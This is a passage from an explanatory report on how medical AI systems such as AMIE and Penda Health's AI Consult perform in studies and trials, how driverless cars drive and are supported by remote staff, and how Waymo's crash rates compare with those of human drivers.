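The emergency cases look more like ordinary medicine, but Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* explains that they all come from admitted patients with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. They can't show how often the system would send a healthy person for needless tests. Where a record lacks an answer, the gatekeeper may make one up. Clinicians who reviewed 71 of the cases corrected the recorded diagnosis in 13, so the answer key is uncertain too. If the other records contain errors at the same rate, a system could score much above 80% only by matching incorrect diagnoses, though the reviewers may have chosen cases that already looked doubtful.

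Another study compared an OpenAI model with doctors on the records of real emergency patients. The model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases and the doctors in 55%, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). However, hospital staff had already questioned the patients and written down what seemed important.

### Actors as patients

Actors playing patients can test whether a system asks the right questions, because they answer only what it asks and the researchers know the diagnosis from the script. In a blinded study published in *Nature* in June 2026, specialists compared how Google's AMIE and 21 primary care doctors managed disease. Google reports that AMIE matched the doctors overall, and that its management plans were more precise and followed guidelines more closely.

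A newer version of AMIE holds video consultations. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) reports a pilot in which an automated rater scored AMIE at 97.5% for clinical reasoning and diagnosis over video, against 76.2% for primary care doctors. For observing and examining the patient, AMIE scored 70.4% over video and 42.5% in text chat, while the doctors scored 55.0% and 26.2%, evidently because text chat gives both less useful evidence. AMIE's lead in examining patients is less certain, because the confidence intervals overlap. AMIE also did well in the main study, which used human raters, but Google still calls it a research system that needs more study before clinical use.

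Trained actors don't bring the anxiety, vagueness and unexpected complaints of real patients. Two people in AMIE's first clinic study had to drop out because they wanted to discuss something other than the reason they had given for their appointment.

### A clinic in Boston

That study took place in a primary care practice at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between April and November 2025. Brodeur and colleagues recruited 100 patients to chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. A doctor watched every chat by screen sharing and could stop it for safety reasons. The doctor who later saw the patient received the transcript and AMIE's list of diagnoses. Eight weeks after the visit, a panel worked out each patient's final diagnosis from their records without seeing AMIE's answers.

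AMIE's top-ranked diagnosis was correct for 55 (56%) of the 98 patients who kept their appointments. The correct diagnosis was among its first three for 75% of patients and its first seven for 90%. Other doctors, who did not know which diagnoses were AMIE's and which were the clinic doctors', rated the two sets as similar in quality. They also rated the treatment plans as similarly safe and appropriate, but the clinic doctors' plans as more practical and better value.

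The clinic doctors could read AMIE's list before making their own diagnosis, which weakens this comparison. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so doctors relied on clinical judgement, which AMIE's list might have influenced. AMIE did somewhat better on those patients than on the ones with a confirming test. On the other hand, the clinic doctors could examine their patients, while AMIE had only the chat.

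Supervisors did not have to stop any of the 100 chats that patients had with AMIE, Google's AI chatbot. The researchers' March 2026 paper mentions three chats in which the supervisor added or corrected something, once because AMIE had described a past operation as a future one. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) puts the number at up to six and notes that Google's parent company funded the study. The headline of Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* overstates the findings. The true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. The study also had no comparison group and excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health complaints.

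### A randomised trial in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, see most of the patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, works inside the electronic medical record. As the clinician types, a language model checks the notes and offers advice on diagnosis and treatment, with a red alert for serious problems. The clinician may ignore the advice. Unlike AMIE, AI Consult doesn't interact with the patient, so its advice depends on what the clinician has asked and recorded.

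An early evaluation of AI Consult covered about 40,000 visits and linked the tool to fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment (Korom and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). Fewer errors do not necessarily make patients healthier, and a later randomised trial tested whether the tool affected patients' health (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The trial assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

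Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, but there is a good case for it because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the other. The researchers conclude that any benefit is probably modest, somewhere between 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients and one more.

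The documented quality of care improved with AI. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they rated the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with AI. The result for treatment plans was almost the same. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) headlines this improvement, although the trial's main result was that treatment failure did not fall significantly.

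One possible reason for the gap is that clinicians often didn't take the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases with a red alert. They judged the model's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them, and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20% of cases and rejected it in 23%. The experts judged the clinician's response unjustified in 72% of cases. Penda also audits its clinicians regularly, so they may have had less room to improve than clinicians elsewhere.

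The trial found no harm from the tool, but it was too small to rule out rare harms. There were 14 deaths or hospital admissions in the AI group and 17 in the other group. Detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

Newer models have since overtaken those used in both clinical studies, and larger or more current trials are on the way. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes a nationwide randomised study with Included Health, a US healthcare provider, as still under way in August 2026. Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess, where consenting patients will receive normal care while researchers compare the system's recommendations with the doctors' decisions.

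### Doctors with a model to hand

The Nairobi clinicians' reluctance recalls a 2024 randomised study by Ethan Goh and colleagues, in which doctors diagnosed written cases with or without access to GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored higher than the doctors who could consult it. CNA's *Dr ChatGPT is getting remarkably good at diagnosing health problems* still cites the result as evidence of how well the models diagnose. The result also shows that doctors given an accurate tool may still be less accurate than the tool.

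Later trials have had mixed results. Goh's group then tested decisions about treatment, which often have several defensible answers. Cohen describes the trial in *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*. Forty-six doctors used a chatbot, and 46 used only internet searches and medical references. The chatbot alone did better than the doctors without one, but this time the doctors who used it did as well as the chatbot.

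In a 2026 trial on rheumatic diseases, doctors using Prof. Valmed, a language model certified in the EU, were faster but no more accurate, according to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026). *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports higher accuracy but also a form of automation bias. These trials do not support a general rule that a doctor with a model does better than either one alone.

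### Chatbots in the public's hands

Patients can use language models without waiting for a clinic to adopt them. Infobae reports that, according to Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman, the company's Copilot and Bing services receive 50 million health questions a day. Nobody reviews the answers from these services before users act on them.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), by a University of Oxford team, describes a randomised study of 1,298 people, each of whom received a short description of a medical problem. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the others used whatever sources they would normally use at home. All participants then said what the condition might be and where they would seek help.

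Only about a third of the participants identified the condition correctly, according to tportal's *Umjetna inteligencija se loše 'igra doktora'*. Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, written by a GP who co-authored the study, reports that chatbot users were worse at identifying the condition than people without a chatbot, and no better at choosing where to seek care. Yet when the researchers gave the same descriptions directly to the models, the models identified relevant conditions in the vast majority of cases.

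In the conversations, some users left out important details, and some chatbots misread what users told them. Often a chatbot mentioned the right condition, but the user didn't notice it or had forgotten it by the end. Researchers who test a model on its own avoid the first problem by giving it the full description, and the last by checking its answer against a key. A person at home has no key, and may not know that a detail such as a new blood pressure tablet matters.

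The participants were playing a role, and people who are really ill might describe their symptoms better or worse. The models are also old, though the author says studies of newer ones suggest the same problems remain. This is plausible, because a model with more medical knowledge still has to find out what the user hasn't mentioned. A system that conducts a structured interview, as AMIE does, might do better, but the Boston study didn't compare AMIE with an ordinary chatbot.

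### Where a system may act alone

None of the clinical systems above has replaced the doctor who makes the diagnosis. The best-known step towards letting a language model act without a doctor is a pilot in Utah, where a system made by the company Doctronic handles prescription renewals. A doctor has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug, and the system decides only whether the patient can continue taking it.

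Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes a system in which the patient picks a previous prescription and answers clinical questions, and the system either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. It covers 190 common drugs and excludes pain medication, ADHD drugs and injectables. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system may handle that class alone. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws don't technically allow this, but Utah waived the requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it won't intervene.

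TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that a doctor was still reviewing every recommendation after five months, so the pilot was less autonomous in its first months than many headlines suggested. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the other 9%. If the system had been working alone, about 65 of these questioned renewals per 1,000 requests would have gone straight to a pharmacy. The agreement rate may also overstate the system's performance, because the doctors judged each case from the information it had gathered. If it failed to ask about a symptom, they might not have known about it either.

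In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend its AI prescription pilot, and in July the board still wanted it halted, according to *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026). The state's AI office replied that doctors were reviewing every case and that the system is not allowed to start a new prescription or change a treatment.

In practice, renewing a prescription can involve diagnosis. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News for *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that patients who come for a renewal sometimes mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician then has to judge whether the drug is causing it. Deciding whether the symptom is harmless or needs a doctor's attention is part of making a diagnosis.

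## How a driverless car drives and when people step in

Utah's prescription system can pass an uncertain case to a doctor while the patient waits, but a driverless car is already in traffic when it meets something confusing. It has to carry on or stop, and a stopped car can block the road. The software therefore has to handle nearly all the driving, with people available for the situations it can't resolve. The companies keep the number of those situations secret.

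### From sensors to steering

Driving software repeats four steps many times a second. It uses sensor readings to detect the objects around the car and list their positions and speeds. It predicts where each object will be over the next few seconds. It plans a path that obeys the law and keeps clear of those predicted positions. Finally, it steers, brakes and accelerates to follow the path.

A prediction usually covers several possibilities. If a cyclist is coming up behind a parked van, the software might estimate an 80% chance that she swings out around it and a 20% chance that she stops. A safe path leaves room for her to do either.

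Suppose the car approaches a red light where a police officer is waving traffic through. The cameras pick up the light and a person in the junction. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, shows how far away she is, and radar shows that she is standing still. The software has to recognise that she is directing traffic and isn't just a pedestrian. It also has to recognise that her wave is meant for the car's lane.

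The prediction also has to account for the officer. Cars on the cross street have a green light, so a forecast based only on the lights would wrongly show them entering the junction while she is holding them back. The planner then needs a rule that an officer's signal outranks a traffic light, and a path with a speed low enough for the car to stop if she raises her hand. Control is the easy part, since the car only has to creep along that path.

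An early error affects every later step. If the software classifies the officer as an ordinary pedestrian, the car waits at the red light however good its planning is. If it classifies a man waving to a friend as an officer, the car may run the light, which is far more dangerous. It therefore makes sense to require stronger evidence for going than for staying. One result is that driverless cars tend to stay still when their software can't interpret a scene reliably.

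### Separate modules or a single network

Waymo combines cameras, lidar and radar with detailed maps of lanes, stop lines and traffic lights, and divides the driving task between software modules. Tesla relies on cameras and a neural network trained end to end, which means it learns from recorded driving to turn images into a path without engineers specifying the steps in between. Tesla's hardware is cheaper, and its system does not need a detailed map of every street. The two approaches overlap in practice, because most modules are also neural networks, and engineers can train an end-to-end system to display the objects it has detected.

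Modules make it easier to find out why a car did something. After the scene with the police officer, an investigator could look up whether the software had listed an officer and what it had predicted the cross traffic would do. Engineers can also test the detector separately on thousands of images and measure its sensitivity and false positive rate. Maps and extra sensors add checks. If the map shows a traffic light where the cameras detect none, something is wrong. Radar still works when low sun dazzles a camera.

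With an end-to-end system, engineers mostly test the behaviour of the whole car. If the car drives through the junction correctly, it may have responded to the officer or merely followed the car in front. To help tell which, engineers can replay the junction in simulation with the officer removed, or with her palm raised, and see whether the car responds differently. Modular systems need such tests too, because parts that work separately may not work together.

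In two minor crashes, a Tesla robotaxi turned into a parking lot and hit a metal chain across the entrance, first in Austin in September 2025 and then in Dallas in May 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). The software may have failed to detect the thin chain, or it may have detected the chain and planned badly. It isn't clear from the published descriptions which happened, and the two faults would need different repairs.

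### Operating limits and the safe stop

Companies enforce some operating limits before a trip begins. Waymo's San Diego service covered about 50 square miles when it opened in September 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*. Its app shows passengers the boundary. A company can also suspend service before a storm. Other limits are harder to enforce in advance, because a street may flood or a crew may close a lane after the car has set off.

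A Level 4 car must be able to bring itself to a safe stop, which engineers call reaching a minimal risk condition. It uses the same steps as in ordinary driving. The software looks for a space, predicts whether the traffic behind will leave room, and steers in. This has to work without outside help, since the car may be stopping because it lost its phone connection. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told the US senator Edward Markey that if no remote specialist responds, a truck will make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, gave him similar assurances.

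Stopping can itself be dangerous. On a fast road without a shoulder, another driver may run into the stationary car. On a narrow street, the stopped car can hold up an ambulance, and stopping near a fire leaves the passengers in danger. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, points out that the companies' assurances assume the car can get off the road without advice, which it may be unable to do.

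If a Waymo car stops in the lane beside the shoulder of a high-speed road, a specially trained employee can use a tool to prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. In February 2026, Waymo wrote that nobody had used the tool outside training.

### The people who remain

A safety monitor rides in the car and can intervene or call for help. Companies generally use monitors until they trust the software to drive without them. Tesla still had one in a robotaxi that hit a water-filled pothole in August 2026, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. Other people work outside the car. Remote assistants advise the software, remote drivers control the car themselves, roadside crews collect cars that can't continue, and depot workers keep the fleet running. In Nashville, Lyft maintains, charges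 and cleans Waymo's cars for a fee per available vehicle, according to Sriram's *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end*.

Waymo described its remote assistants in a letter to Markey on 17 February 2026. When a car's software meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, and an available assistant gives advice, usually within seconds. The assistant might check whether the car is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle. Assistants don't watch cars continuously, and the software keeps control throughout and can reject their advice. Waymo gives the example of a car that waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter that path.

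Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, half of them based in the Philippines, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is one agent for every 43 cars, too few to drive them all remotely. In further support of its account, Waymo reports that TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited the programme in 2025 and confirmed that it followed the industry's best practice for remote assistance.

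But the staffing figures are a poor guide to how often the cars need help. Waymo's cars were driving about four million miles a week, or roughly 340 miles per hour of agent time on duty. If each request took 30 seconds, the agents could have handled as many as one every three miles, though the real rate may be far lower. Waymo argues that the number of requests is not a useful measure of performance, because the software resolves the vast majority before an agent answers. It also calls the number a trade secret. All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, a figure needed to assess how much of the driving each company has handed over to software.

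The car's ability to reject a remote agent's guidance also has limits. Markey's office describes a case in which a remote agent gave a Waymo car wrong information and the car then illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. A car can reject a path that runs into a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist, but it is much less able to catch a wrong answer about what a bus or a police officer is signalling, because the car requests help when its software can't interpret the signal.

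Delay is a smaller problem when remote staff advise a car than when they drive it. The median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds between Waymo's cars and its US centres, and 250 milliseconds for its centres abroad. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds, in which a car at 30 mph travels about four metres, can make remote driving dangerous. But the office acknowledges that no research has found a dangerous delay for remote assistance, and Waymo reasonably replies that the software keeps braking and steering while it waits for advice.

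### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla lets remote operators drive its cars, but it told Markey in March 2026 that they do so only as a last resort. They can take control only when the car is stopped or moving at 2 mph or less, and the system then limits them to 10 mph. This lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

By September 2026, Tesla had told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, about five crashes in which a remote operator had taken control. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* summarises them.

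| Date and place | What the car hit under remote control | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | A metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | A construction barrier | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | A tree stump | 2 mph |
| August 2026, Dallas | A parked SUV | About 0.4 mph |
| August 2026, Austin | A dumpster | About 1 mph |

The count was still five in late November, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla. As Electrek remarks, every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision, but this is because the reports contain only crashes. Tesla doesn't disclose how many interventions went well. Remote drivers also get the hardest manoeuvres, in dead ends and narrow gaps where the software has already failed to make progress. The five crashes show that a stuck car can still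 crash after a person takes control, but we can't tell from them how risky remote driving is.

These crashes were also hard to find. The descriptions of the first two became public only in May 2026, when Tesla stopped redacting its crash narratives, and the Houston report was the first to list the driver as remote. Markey had asked each company about crashes in which remote staff were involved. Tesla replied but did not answer that question, although two of the five crashes had already happened. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* warns that companies' reports may be incomplete or unverified.

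### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes they also send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its taxi service, that the cars wait until an assistant deals with the request.

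The first traffic lights failed around noon, and for several hours the cars coped. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began recalling some of them because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. At about 5.55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back to the depot.

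Remote assistance is vulnerable to this kind of event because companies can staff it on the assumption that requests will arrive at different times. Suppose, as an invented example, that the agents on duty can answer 140 requests a minute. At 130 requests a minute, hardly any car waits long. At 170, the queue grows by 30 a minute, so after ten minutes 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes more than two minutes to reach an agent. A fairly small excess can therefore turn a delay of seconds into one that blocks a junction. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks. A car without a connection can't reach an agent.

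Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some stops had ordinary causes such as congestion. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, wrongly reports these stops as nearly 1,600 stalled vehicles. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to move the rest, which city officials quoted by Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, put at more than 60 cars. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars also successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

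Bilal Mahmood, a city supervisor, described video of stopped Waymos holding up fire trucks and buses. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), the company acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which its cars obstructed emergency vehicles. It also said it knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved themselves, which is the job of Waymo's roadside crew.

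Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there can cross dark junctions without asking a person. This removes the queue, but also a human check that Waymo had introduced as a precaution. The change is also specific to power cuts. Axios raises the prospect that hundreds of robotaxis could freeze in an earthquake, flood or fire, when there might be no single instruction that suits every street. Missy Cummings of George Mason University said the outage showed a need to regulate remote operations (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Insurance Journal, 2025).

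Problems continued after the power cut. Walford reports that San Francisco needed tow trucks to clear Waymo cars from gridlock on 4 July 2026. That month, NHTSA's administrator gave driverless car developers until the end of July to stop their vehicles from interfering with emergency crews.

### Where driverless services run

Waymo is by far the largest robotaxi operator in the United States. By October 2026 it served 15 metropolitan areas and gave more than 500,000 paid rides a week, up from about 50,000 in May 2024, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Teenagers aged 13 and over can ride without an adult in eight cities, so there may be nobody in the car who knows how to drive.

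Waymo doesn't publish its fleet size by city. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, reports Bloomberg's September estimates of more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, 900 in Los Angeles, 500 in Phoenix, about 300 in Austin and far fewer in the newest markets. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that California's regulator counted 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state that month, or about 357,000 a week. Most of Waymo's passengers are therefore probably in California. Its cars drive nearly half of their miles there without a passenger, so ride counts understate how much driving the software does.

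Zoox carries passengers in a purpose-built vehicle without a steering wheel, in cities including Las Vegas and San Francisco. It told Markey in March 2026 that it operated under a federal exemption for demonstrations. In China, Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run driverless taxis in several large cities.

Tesla's service is much smaller than Waymo's. In mid-2026 it had about 16 active cars in Austin, seven in Dallas and three in Houston, according to Electrek, citing the website Robotaxi Tracker. Tesla has since opened public rides in the Cybercab, its purpose-built robotaxi, but limits its driverless service to low-speed streets. The company reported 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October 2026. Waymo adds around 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), so it covers Tesla's total in about six days.

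## Comparing driverless cars' crash rates with human drivers'

Waymo reports that, up to June 2026, its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, counted a broader set of crashes, those that people would normally report to the police, and found that the cars' rate was 68% lower than human drivers'. Both results depend on which crashes, miles and drivers the researchers counted, and a single choice can change a result by about ten percentage points.

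### Which crashes count

An NHTSA order requires US companies to report a crash if the automation was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Until June 2025 the order covered almost any contact, and one reported crash was a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. Human drivers generally have to report only crashes that hurt someone or cause more than about $1,000 of damage, so comparing the raw counts would make driverless cars look worse than they are.

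In the IIHS study *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) dealt with this problem by reading the reports. They started with 1,692 records on Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, leaving 977 incidents. They dropped 239 that happened off public roads or while a person was driving, or that weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate touching a car. Two more had no usable description. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name. They answered yes for 80 and maybe for 79, together 22% of the 736.

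Of those 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver. Only 25 of those were a definite yes, so including the maybes raises Waymo's crash rate.

These judgements are subjective, but they would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 reportable crashes instead of 64. The researchers set aside 308 other driverless Waymo incidents as too minor, and nearly half of those would have to be reportable for Waymo's crash rate to match the human rate.

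The researchers also checked how often the company's reports mentioned police involvement. The share was 68% for the definite cases, 42% for the possible ones and 16% for the rest, which they take as a sign that their count is, if anything, too high. The percentages don't quite support that, because 16% of the 577 incidents they set aside is about 92, which brings the total with police involvement to roughly 180, more than the 159 they counted. Police may well attend a minor collision because one of the cars has no driver. Even if Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its crash rate would still be about 64% below the human one.

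Waymo doesn't count crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data on human drivers also leave out vehicles that weren't touched. The same rule applies to robotaxis and human drivers, but if a driver swerves around a robotaxi stopped in the road and hits someone else, the crash doesn't count against the robotaxi.

### Which miles count

The IIHS comparison takes two divisions:

Waymo: 64 crashes ÷ 50.0 million miles = 1.28 per million miles

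Human drivers: 901,525 crashes ÷ 221,992 million miles = 4.06 per million miles

Waymo's rate is 32% of the human one, or 68% lower. The 95% confidence interval runs from 60% to 75% lower.

Federal rules don't require companies to publish their mileage, and only Waymo published enough for the study. Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned, had 41 reportable driverless crashes in the same data, but outsiders can't calculate its crash rate without its mileage. The 68% figure therefore applies only to Waymo.

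The human crash rate counts each vehicle in a crash separately, because a fleet's own records also count each of its vehicles. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Waymo gives the national rates for 2022 as 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's rate with the 1.9 figure would make human drivers look much safer than they are.

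Empty cars, by contrast, make Waymo's injury rate look better. Nobody was on board in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes, so there were fewer people to hurt. Of those 31 crashes, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% when the car had passengers. This explains some of the 81% reduction in injury crashes that Teoh and colleagues found. Waymo has a good reply on whether its cars drive better. It says that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated are also down by 82%.

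The crash rate per mile driven is a less complete measure of whether the service makes travel safer. If every passenger mile took two miles of driving, as is nearly the case for Waymo in California, an 82% reduction per mile driven would shrink to about 64% per passenger mile, assuming the passengers would otherwise have driven themselves.

### Which roads and drivers to compare with

Human crash rates vary widely from place to place. The IIHS researchers used police-reported crashes from the same four urban areas and years, and left out interstates and freeways because Waymo's driverless cars didn't use them then. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including them would have lowered the human crash rate.

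| City | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's miles | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 million | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 million | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 million | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 million | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

Austin is the exception, but human drivers would also have had about two crashes over such a short distance, so we can learn almost nothing from the comparison there. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes.

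Phoenix accounts for more than half of Waymo's miles and has the highest human crash rate, partly because Arizona's threshold for reporting damage is only $300. This barely distorts the average, since weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there changes the overall reduction from 68% to 67%.

Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles, and Waymo's current figures use it too. Dense districts have more crashes, so the adjustment raises the human rate that Waymo is compared with.

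The effect is large in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS rate for the wider San Francisco area is 1.27, or about 1.9 after Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the two benchmarks almost agree once both include that correction. San Francisco also accounts for more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo says human drivers would have had. Using the lower San Francisco rate in Waymo's calculation would change its overall reduction in injury crashes from 82% to roughly 71%.

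Waymo's version is probably more accurate, because the IIHS area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, and Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't match where the cars drove. But a reader who sees only the 82% figure can't tell how much of it comes from one city's benchmark.

Neither study adjusts for time of day. Human drivers crash more often late at night, and 41% of Waymo's reportable crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo drives a larger share of its miles at night than people do, the lack of adjustment makes Waymo look worse in the comparison.

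Analysts also object, Quartz reports, that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Using a local benchmark answers this objection for those roads, but it doesn't show how the cars would perform in places unlike those. For example, none of the cities in Waymo's figures gets much snow.

The average driver is also a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues accept that having fewer crashes than people do doesn't make a fleet "safe". Ordinary drivers, including drunk ones, are still the right comparison for working out what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary driving. Someone deciding whether to give up their own careful driving needs a stricter comparison, which nobody can yet calculate from police data because there is no record of how many miles people drive sober and attentive.

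Insurance claims are a partial substitute. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25 million miles. According to Waymo, its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general, and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. The newer cars are a somewhat tougher comparison because they have better safety equipment, but their drivers may still include people who are drunk.

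### Crashes that people never report

The US government estimates that about a third of injury crashes and more than half of crashes that only damage property are not reported to the police. A robotaxi's sensors record its crashes, and its operator risks penalties for hiding them. Comparing robotaxi records with police figures for human drivers therefore makes human drivers look safer than they are.

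Waymo adjusts the human injury-crash rate to account for crashes not reported to police. The government estimates that police hear about only 68 of every 100 injury crashes, so Waymo divides the human rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this adjustment, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The adjustment is reasonable, but it applies a national estimate to a handful of cities, and Waymo concedes that under-reporting may vary by location.

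Waymo doesn't correct the human figures for unreported airbag crashes or serious injuries, which if anything favours the human drivers. The IIHS researchers don't correct the human figures at all. Instead, they count only the robotaxi crashes that a reasonable person would report, which removes those that a human driver would probably not have reported.

### How much could be chance

Waymo's headline figures include how many serious crashes it avoided, but not how many it had. Up to March 2026, Waymo reported 47 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94%. Since 47 is 94% of 50, this implies that human drivers would have had 50 such crashes and Waymo had 3.

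Three is a small number, and an equally safe fleet might have had one or six by luck. The usual way to allow for this is the Poisson distribution, which describes how much a count of rare, independent events varies. For a count of 3, the 95% confidence interval for the true average is 0.6 to 8.8. Dividing both limits by 50 gives between 1% and 18% of the human rate, a reduction of about 82% to 99%. The table repeats the calculation for the editions before and after.

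| Figures up to | Driverless miles | Reduction Waymo reports | Serious crashes human drivers would have had | Waymo's serious crashes | Range for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 171 million | 92% | 38 | 3 | 77% to 98% |
| March 2026 | 221 million | 94% | 50 | 3 | 82% to 99% |
| June 2026 | 271 million | 95% | 58 | 3 | 85% to 99% |

Waymo's reported reduction in serious crashes rose from 92% to 95% because it added 100 million miles without adding a serious crash to its count. At its earlier rate, it would have had one or two more, and the chance of having none was about 17%, so luck could explain the change. A reporting delay could also explain it, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only once it has a police report that says so, and marks the others as "unknown". Waymo adds recent miles to the total immediately, but may not count a recent serious crash until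 later.

These ranges account for chance but not for a poorly chosen benchmark. Larger counts also show fewer crashes than the human benchmark, which is more reassuring. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had been in about 183 crashes that caused any injury, and the company estimates that human drivers would have had 1,024. Waymo (2026) counts all such crashes, including those that other drivers caused.

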